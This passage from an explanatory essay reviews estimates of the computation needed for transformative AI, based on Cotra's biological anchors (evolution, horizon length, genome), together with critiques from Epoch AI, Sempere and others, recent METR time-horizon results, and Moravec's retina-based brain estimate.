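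Despite these reasons to lower it, she keeps the median at 10^41 FLOP, though she gives substantial probability to lower amounts. One reason is that she may have undercounted. She leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for the smallest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She calls leaving the median alone "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Another reason is that her hypothesis based on training a brain-sized neural network on tasks that take about a year has a median of 10^38 FLOP. Moving the evolution anchor below that would be odd, because the anchor is meant for people who think our training methods are worse than the neural network hypothesis assumes.

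Marius Hobbhahn, a critic whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Unlike gradient descent, evolution makes its changes at random and waits to see which animals survive. The exact weight makes little difference to Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so that removing them barely changes the result. (It also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is not Cotra's number.)

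### The cost of a world to evolve in

Brains evolved in response to food, predators, weather and one another. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only the neurons. To calculate what a neuron does, one also has to calculate what the animal senses, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. Sempere had found the anchor persuasive because he agrees that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, so it matters to him that a rerun could take many orders of magnitude more computation than Cotra estimates.

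Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be. Sempere gives the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as a simple example, and a £1.2 billion weather and climate supercomputer, at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, as a complex one. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run simulations like these for the whole of evolution, or 10^16 seconds. Minecraft would take 5 × 10^11 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an older simulation of the atmosphere, at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

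But this is the price of one world built for a few players, and Cotra's estimate has 10^21 worms in it. If every worm needed its own computer capable of running Minecraft, the cost would be

10^21 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^48 FLOP,

or 50 million times her total. A blogger called Meandering moose went further and counted atoms: 10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the surroundings × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP, at one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP is far too little for an atom and that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary.

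Cotra expects environments to need much less compute to run than the models that learn in them. Supplying text and images takes almost no compute. The game-playing programs of 2020 used roughly as much as the games, and the programs could grow much larger. This is a good reply for large models, since a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would use 20,000 times as much compute as Minecraft. But Minecraft uses 50 million times as much as a nematode at 10^4 FLOP/s. Her reply therefore works better if developers spend the 10^41 FLOP on large models in environments that need little compute, a possibility she allows, than if they literally repeat the history of life.

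Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that developers would need to copy nature. Testing an animal's abilities could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a realistic one. They considered putting the evolving minds into robots, so that the real world would supply the environment, but important stages of evolution might then take millions of years. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report, thinks a rerun of evolution would also need simulated bodies and as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored. She thinks the simulation could take up a significant part of the total computation but gives no figure.

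Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the environment that would take the least compute to simulate and still be good enough, and gave up after about 20 hours. They could make the simulated Earth smaller or coarser, or skip the periods when little happened, but each shortcut relied on a guess about what had mattered. This is a problem for anyone who uses evolution as an upper bound. The bound is convincing because evolution did produce human intelligence, and each shortcut makes the proposed run less like the process we know worked.

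Sempere suggests that most readers should shift their expectations about AI by only 0.1% to 10%, and that those who relied mainly on this anchor should shift them by more.

### Estimates from energy

One can also estimate evolution's computation from the energy available to it, without counting animals. Erdil did this using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. This minimum rises with temperature. Carlsmith's 10^21 figure for the brain is also based on the principle.

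Erdil's calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct it, starts with the roughly 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth takes in and gives off each year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so at most 4 × 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^-23) ≈ 10^47 bits can be erased a year. Erdil then reduces this by about 11 orders of magnitude. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, and real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. He removes another two or three orders of magnitude because most of Earth's energy has nothing to do with evolution, and two more because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3. This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

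Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was still too generous. In place of the physical minimum, they used the efficiency of a human being. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. They also tried a version that divides the brain's FLOP by the energy in everything a person eats. They assume that the average joule reaching Earth did no more computing than a joule used by a person, which seems safe, since much of the sunlight is reflected or absorbed by the air. Their results, in FLOP, were:

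| Energy converted at | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 6.2 × 10^35 | 6.2 × 10^41 | 6.2 × 10^46 |
| The brain's efficiency | 1.7 × 10^36 | 8.7 × 10^37 | 6.1 × 10^40 |
| The whole body's efficiency | 1.8 × 10^35 | 1.8 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^40 |

The two upper bounds based on people, about 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, are at least a million times lower than the one based on Landauer's principle. They are also slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and the corresponding best guesses are 1,000 to 6,000 times below it.

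It is tempting to treat this as confirmation of Cotra's estimate by an independent method, but the match is less impressive than it looks. If all of Earth's energy over a billion years did as much computing per joule as a brain, the total would be

4 × 10^24 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^47 FLOP.

This is about three million times their upper bound of 6 × 10^40. They must have applied other large reductions that their text doesn't explain. Their method also depends directly on the brain figure, unlike Cotra's count of worms. With a brain figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, both of their upper bounds would be a hundred times higher and exceed her estimate.

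An energy budget can't settle the argument about environments either, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a storm or a forest than the real one used. Ahuja and Schmidt, who published the work as a draft, warn that converting the planet's energy into FLOP this way might be fundamentally flawed.

### We could only have evolved where evolution succeeded

All of these estimates assume that evolution on Earth was typical. Shulman and Bostrom question how we could know this. Every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced human-level intelligence, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observer selection effect, because only planets where such intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question.

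If evolution rarely succeeds, 10^41 FLOP is the compute it used on a planet where it did. A developer who used the same amount would probably get nothing, and might have to simulate many planets to get one success. Erdil applied this to Cotra's anchor and suggested dividing the compute by the probability of success. If one planet in a million succeeds, for example, the estimate rises to 10^41 × 10^6 = 10^47 FLOP. But the selection effect makes this probability very hard to estimate.

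Shulman and Bostrom's replies depend on how to reason from the fact that one exists, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all humans. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason, other things equal, to favour theories on which many observers exist.

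In their example, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if a coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. If you add self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so you should consider heads and tails equally likely.

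The self-indication assumption nearly removes the worry about evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as if it were that rare, so we should strongly favour the theory that it evolves easily. But almost no evidence could change this conclusion. The same reasoning would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we had initially given the idea any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable.

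Under self-sampling alone, our own existence isn't evidence either way, because every civilisation in both cases comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. We then have to look for evidence that the selection effect didn't guarantee we would find.

Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. We would still be here if octopuses and crows were stupid, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system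 to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman describes three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from there, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the worm-like ancestor may already have had, by great luck, a brain design that could be extended a long way. The absence of other species at our level is weak evidence about which is right, because the first species to get there may prevent the rest from following. If the luck was in the ancestor's neurons, it would matter to developers only if artificial neurons lack whatever made the real ones special.

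The timing of evolution is the other main source of evidence, and the physicist Brandon Carter thought it showed that we were lucky. Life took about 4 billion years to produce us, on a planet that will be habitable for about 5.5 billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were about as long as a planet stays habitable. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer than that to evolve on a typical planet, and that most planets like ours never produce it.

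But the timing of evolution on Earth also limits how lucky we can have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among people who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end of the hour. So the more hard locks there are, the less time is left. In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion years, which is longer than we would expect if there had been very many hard steps.

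The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows roughly as t^n. We appeared after about four fifths of Earth's habitable period. If there are seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that complete them all would do so this early (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21), compared with about 2 in 10 billion if there are a hundred (0.8^100). Under the same model, probably at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If most of what AI developers need to reproduce evolved that recently, the selection effect matters much less.

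In the discussion under his essay, Erdil used this model to estimate the correction to compute. He put the chance of success on a given planet at about 1 in 10^20, so simulating 10^20 planets would raise Cotra's figure from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP. But a simulated planet doesn't have to become uninhabitable, so developers could run one simulation for longer instead. With ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long would be 100^10 = 10^20 times as likely to succeed, and the total would be only 10^41 × 100 = 10^43 FLOP. The correction is larger when there are fewer hard steps, and reaches the full factor of 10^20 with a single step. Ahuja and Schmidt report his overall conclusion as an increase of at most six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP.

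The correction might also be unnecessary. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps were less improbable than Carter believed. If so, evolution on Earth was more typical than he thought, and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would need little or no increase to account for luck.

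## The view that a model's running cost fixes its size, and its size fixes its training cost

Cotra puts more trust in a method that starts from the finished AI than in the lifetime and evolution anchors, which add up computation that nature has already done and don't depend on the AI's size. She uses the brain figure to estimate how much compute a transformative model would take to run. Neural networks that take more compute to run usually have more parameters, so this estimate also suggests how large the model would be. Larger networks need more training data, and the amount of data largely determines the training compute.

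She writes the calculation as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's running compute and P is its number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α data points, where K and α are constants that Cotra estimates from theory and from existing networks. H is the length of one data point. Her three neural network anchors differ only in H.

F and H both use the subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. This makes the speed of the hardware irrelevant. People read three or four words per second. As Epoch AI explains, a language model that ran on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words per second would do about as much computation per subjective second as a brain.

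### From the brain figure to a number of parameters

Cotra multiplies the brain figure by ten, so F = 10^15 × 10 = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She explained the factor in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A transformative model could probably be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than natural ones, which raises it by a couple of orders of magnitude; she also used this gap to adjust the lifetime anchor. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, capture more detail and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy better than leaves do, but they cost far more to manufacture. Together, the two adjustments raise the figure by about one order of magnitude.

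To get from F to P, she estimates how many FLOP a network performs per parameter per second. In the simplest networks, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, or 2 FLOP. Typical designs use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. She expects a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, for three reasons. Each synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four, so a model that handles one word per pass would need a few passes per second. And people react in about a quarter of a second, or a tenth for fighter pilots, which suggests four to ten passes per second.

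Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, or between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Developers have a reason to keep the number of parameters down, since fewer parameters need less data, so Cotra favours the higher ratios a little. She settles on about 30:

P = 10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters.

The implied parameter count is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The ratio of computation to parameters reflects how people usually build networks, but they can build them differently. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters. Google's GShard has many parameters but uses only a small fraction of them in each forward pass.

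### From parameters to data

Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the data by 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700. For the brain-sized model, these values give

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points,

or about two for every parameter. Before we can convert this into compute, we need to know how much experience goes into one data point.

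In the interview with Filan, Cotra gives examples of how long a data point can take. For a language model, it could be a single word, because feedback on each prediction is immediate. For a program that plays StarCraft, it could be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. For a student, it could be an hour of work on a mathematics problem before checking the answer. In evolution, it could be the months or years an animal lives before it has either reproduced or failed to.

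She calls H the effective horizon length, and defines it as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model helped. Horizons are long when feedback is rare, consequences take a long time to unfold, or the situations that matter most seldom come up.

Noisy feedback also increases the data a model needs, but Cotra treats it separately from horizon length. An image classifier that learns whether it was right on only one picture in ten needs more pictures, but it can process them all at the same time. A robot learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour before it gets any result, even if the result is perfectly clear. The only way to shorten this is to reward it for steps along the way. Cotra is willing to assume that future tasks will be about as noisy as current ones,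 but not that horizons, which had been getting longer, will stay the same. In 2015, programs learning Atari games looked about seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 programs playing more complex games looked minutes ahead.

Long horizons increase the compute needed for training. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, gives the example of practising on a billion video games. If each game takes ten hours, the model has to play for ten billion hours, whereas it can predict a billion words with fairly little compute.

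### Three horizons and three totals

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and gives every factor of ten within a range the same probability. The median of the short range is about 32 seconds. With that horizon, the formula gives

10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The medium range has a median of 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, and the long range has a median of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. The same multiplication for each, next to the published medians, looks like this:

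| Anchor | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Multiplying central values | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 s | 32 s | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10^6 s | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 s | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 10^37 |

(Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours. This must be a slip, since only 10^6 seconds, about 12 days, fits her median of a year.)

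Multiplying the central values gives higher results than Cotra's medians because she combines a probability distribution for each quantity. The median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians.

Epoch AI's and Cotra's figures for the short and long anchors also differ by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, probably because of rounding. The three anchors differ only in their horizons, which are 1,000 times apart, so their medians should be about 1,000 times apart too. If the medium anchor is at 3 × 10^34, the others should be near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37. On a log scale, both are almost exactly halfway between two powers of ten, and it looks as though Cotra rounded one down and the other up while Epoch AI did the reverse. If these unrounded medians are right, the multiplied values are about seven times too high in all three rows.

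The formula has no factor of three for the backward pass. Including one would add half an order of magnitude, much less than the uncertainty about horizons.

### Why an error in the brain figure counts almost twice

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor partly because a network that takes more compute to run also needs more data. Her formula for training compute includes F both directly and through the parameter count P, which is proportional to F. Training compute therefore grows as F × F^0.8 = F^1.8. If the brain figure is ten times too low, the training estimate is 10^1.8 ≈ 63 times too low.

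Scaling the medium anchor's median across Carlsmith's range for the brain figure gives:

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | F | P | Training compute, medium horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10^15 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 10^17 | 10^18 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^38 FLOP |

The estimate of brain FLOP per second varies by a factor of 10,000, and the training compute varies by a factor of about 16 million. Cotra told Filan that the brain estimate was the most important input to get right, because all of her anchors use it directly or indirectly. She ranked horizon length second.

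### How long are the horizons?

In the report, Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She finds anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the training compute by ten.

Cotra expects long horizons because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would have to take on unfamiliar jobs or understand new research fields, and no training set could cover all of these in advance. Gradient descent learns slowly by comparison. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thinks researchers are unlikely to write a learning algorithm as efficient as a human. She expects them instead to use gradient descent to train a model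 that has its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning.

Finding out whether a change has made a model better at learning requires giving it something to learn and seeing how well it does. Natural selection acted on animals' learning over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra takes months or years as the default horizon. She imagines several copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for subjective years. Or a model might spend subjective years, perhaps a few hours in real time, on a novel or a proof before a person judged the result.

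She also gives reasons why much shorter horizons might be enough. People can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision can consist of many short steps of reasoning, which a model could learn separately. Skills learned on short problems can also carry over to long ones, just as someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length.

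Some long-range behaviour may also be too simple to need many examples. Suppose a simulated body has to learn to walk, and earns its reward only for walking left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the limbs is complicated but gives feedback at every step, while "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is very easy to represent. If the model needs a million examples of the former and 100 of the latter, the average horizon is

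(10^6 × 1 + 100 × 10^4) ÷ (10^6 + 100) ≈ 2 steps.

Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. The program had a horizon of about two minutes, while Cotra puts a typical game at about 20 minutes. It still beat strong players because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

Most training will mix skills with different horizons, and Cotra describes three views of what the average, or effective, horizon will be. Some researchers expect training to consist mostly of predicting what comes next. A model would learn useful concepts from a huge amount of quick feedback and then need very little practice on tasks with longer horizons, so the effective horizon would stay close to the short end of the range.

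Others expect long tasks to take most of the compute, even if they make up a small share of the data. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average length is about 0.01 × 3.2 × 10^7 = 320,000 seconds, or nearly four days.

An intermediate possibility is that a model needs fewer and fewer examples as the horizon grows. Cotra models this with ten horizons, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the rest going to the longest. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes when q = 0.8 and about 4.4 years when q = 0.2, roughly 150,000 times as long. Even when q = 0.8, only about one example in two million has the longest horizon, but those examples account for more than half of the average, so an estimate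 of H can depend mainly on examples that are very rare in training.

Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that long tasks dominate, but ended up very unsure. She gives 20% to the short anchor, 30% to the medium and 15% to the long. Epoch AI lists the short and long weights the other way round, at 15% and 20%. The total is still 65%, but five percentage points move from the short anchor, at about 10^31 FLOP, to the long anchor, at about 10^38 FLOP.

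She considers the medium anchor the most likely because she finds it easier to believe that developers could shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. She calls the long anchor a "naive" default, meaning that it uses standard assumptions and no shortcuts. She thinks there is about an 80% chance that the long anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough with 2020 methods, though she can see how someone might put the chance at a third.

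### A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a much smaller P. Evolution selected among genomes, which are compact and direct the growth of large brains, rather than adjusting the brain's synapses one by one. Cotra therefore considers a model that takes as much compute to run as before, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The horizon has to be long because the model's training would do what evolution did. She uses horizons of one to 32 years, with an average of about five years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds.

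Multiplying central values gives

10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra's median is 3 × 10^33, a tenth of this, for the same reason that her other medians are lower than the multiplied values. The model has about 400,000 times fewer parameters than the brain-sized one, so it needs about 400,000^0.8 ≈ 30,000 times fewer data points. Training it therefore takes less compute than the long anchor does, despite its longer horizons.

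In the interview with Filan, she placed this anchor halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Engineers would still have to search for a baby's learning algorithm, but gradient descent would make the search far more efficient than natural selection was.

She doubts that researchers could build such a model soon. It would perform 10^16 ÷ (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with about 30 for the ordinary design. Researchers don't need to understand how the brain works to build a normal network, because training fills in the details. With so few parameters, they would have to supply much of the structure themselves, perhaps by finding out how genes direct the brain's development. If compact designs were easy to find, developers would probably already use them to save money. Nobody knows whether gradient descent could search the space of such compact models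 well, either.

Filan was reminded of HyperNEAT, a method in which an evolutionary algorithm finds a small network that takes the positions of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. He called it one of his favourite ideas in machine learning but said it almost certainly doesn't work.

Cotra finds another reading of the genome anchor more convincing. The model could be an ordinary large network, and the genome would only indicate how much of its learning has to happen over long horizons. But she thinks the evidence from meta-learning counts against this too. She considers a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. She assumes that it would need at least a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power, or 10^11 FLOP/s, and 3 × 10^9 parameters. By the ordinary formula, training would take

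10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had done it by 2020. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If training needed only one hour-long data point for each byte of it, the compute would be

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP,

which would cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning and hadn't produced anything of the kind. Like her market argument against the lifetime anchor, this assumes that someone would have known how to set up the training. She gives the genome anchor 10%.

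### Can anyone measure a horizon?

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI examined whether horizon length predicts training compute and ended up doubting that forecasters could use it. One example compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback arrives in less than a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. The horizons could differ by a factor of 100 million. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model would need 100 million times as much compute to learn to run a company as a model of the same size would need to learn to balance the pole.

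But people usually learn to run a company by learning to write, negotiate and read accounts, with quick feedback on each, and not by running one company after another for years to see whether each fails. A developer can similarly do most of a model's training on short tasks and use long ones only at the end, or start with easy versions of a task and make them harder. Using the horizon of the whole task then overestimates the training compute. One could divide training into phases and estimate a horizon for each, but the researcher had not tested this. Nobody knows how to break a task like running a company into parts, or how much each part matters.

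Horizons are also hard to measure by experiment. Someone would have to train many models of different sizes on the task, with good settings for each, and see how the data they need grows with size. Even leading laboratories have got such measurements wrong. Theory gives the hypothesis some support, since longer tasks in reinforcement learning (training by reward) are known to need proportionally more samples, but the researcher found the experimental evidence inconclusive.

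Cotra spreads her probability for H over nine orders of magnitude rather than claiming to have measured it. The Epoch researcher accepts this as a reasonable use of the idea, but doubts that anyone could narrow the range enough to justify the effort. The researcher would lean towards shorter horizons, because developers have so often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones. This directly challenges Cotra's weights, since moving from the medium to the short anchor cuts the estimate by a factor of about 1,000.

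### Chinchilla and the amount of data

The exponent α is easier to test than the horizon, at least for language. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 300 billion. It performed better than Gopher. The researchers concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters and data in the same proportion. In Cotra's formula, this means α = 1, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

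For her brain-sized model, the Chinchilla rule gives 20 × 3 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times the 6.5 × 10^14 data points from her own constants. At three tokens per subjective second, the pace she uses for GPT-3, a model that learned only by predicting tokens would need

10^16 × 1/3 × 6 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

This result is close to the median of Cotra's short anchor, partly by luck. The horizon here is a third of a second, about 96 times shorter than her 32 seconds, while the data is only about nine times larger. The result is therefore about a tenth of the 2 × 10^32 FLOP that came from multiplying Cotra's central values, and it is close to her median only because that median is also far below the multiplied value. The rule also makes the estimate slightly more sensitive to the brain figure. With α = 1, a tenfold error in F produces a hundredfold error in training compute.

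Other experiments have given very different exponents. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* pointed out that the published values range from about 0.3 to 1.6, and estimated that a model would therefore need between 10^7 and 10^24 data points. The Epoch researcher replied that the measurements were noisy, that Chinchilla's was the most careful one for language, and that an exponent of 1 was still more likely than not.

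The commenter's range is also too wide, because it changes α without changing K, and any realistic choice of constants has to fit existing models. The brain-sized model would be about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If every version of the formula gave the same data requirement for a model of GPT-3's size, the highest and lowest exponents would give requirements for the brain-sized model that differ by a factor of 1,700^1.3 ≈ 16,000. That is still four orders of magnitude, but much less than the range of possible horizons.

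### Models that now do a week's work

Since 2020, developers have trained models mainly to predict the next token, and those models can now complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

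In January 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she predicted that month that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

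The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92, but the doubling time hardly changed. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

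METR's time horizon measures the length of task a trained model can do, while Cotra's H is how much experience a model needs during training to learn whether a change helped, a difference AI Futures Project notes. If the two were the same, a model of GPT-3's size would need 1,700 × (1.75 × 10^11)^0.8 ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 data points to learn week-long tasks. At 40 hours each, that is nearly 8 billion years of experience, far more than any developer has used to train a model. Either the effective horizon of a week's programming is far shorter than a week, or the formula is wrong for such tasks. Both possibilities count against using the length of a job to estimate the compute needed to learn it, and both support the view of researchers who expected short-horizon training to dominate.

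The models' remaining weaknesses fit Cotra's reasoning better. Besides training them to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

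Slow feedback is only one possible explanation. A philosophical argument takes minutes to read, but it may be hard to score because experts disagree about the answer. Still, if a transformative model has to choose research directions well, and developers can't find quicker signals that teach it to, part of its training would have the long horizons that Cotra worried about. That part could account for most of the training compute even if it were small.

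## The view that running cost is the figure that matters

Cotra uses the brain figure as a step towards estimating training compute, but other forecasters have used it directly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive at about the time computers became fast enough to run it. Byrnes uses the figure to estimate how big a computer a human-level system would need once people knew how to build one, rather than to predict a date. He is interested in the computer's size because it affects who could have such a system.

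### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

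100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but we can compare them at this level of precision. Moravec's figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's central value.

Moravec checks his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because Moravec has no separate evidence for that fraction.

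In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He instead counted the links between cortical columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons. With 10^14 links, each carrying 100 spikes a second, he got 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals was a poor way to measure computation because only the end result matters.

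His own estimate had also grown over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls these stages:

| When | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The last increase didn't delay the forecast, because he had also found that the price of computing was falling faster than he had thought. Price mattered because he saw no reason to spend millions of dollars on a machine that did what any person could do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

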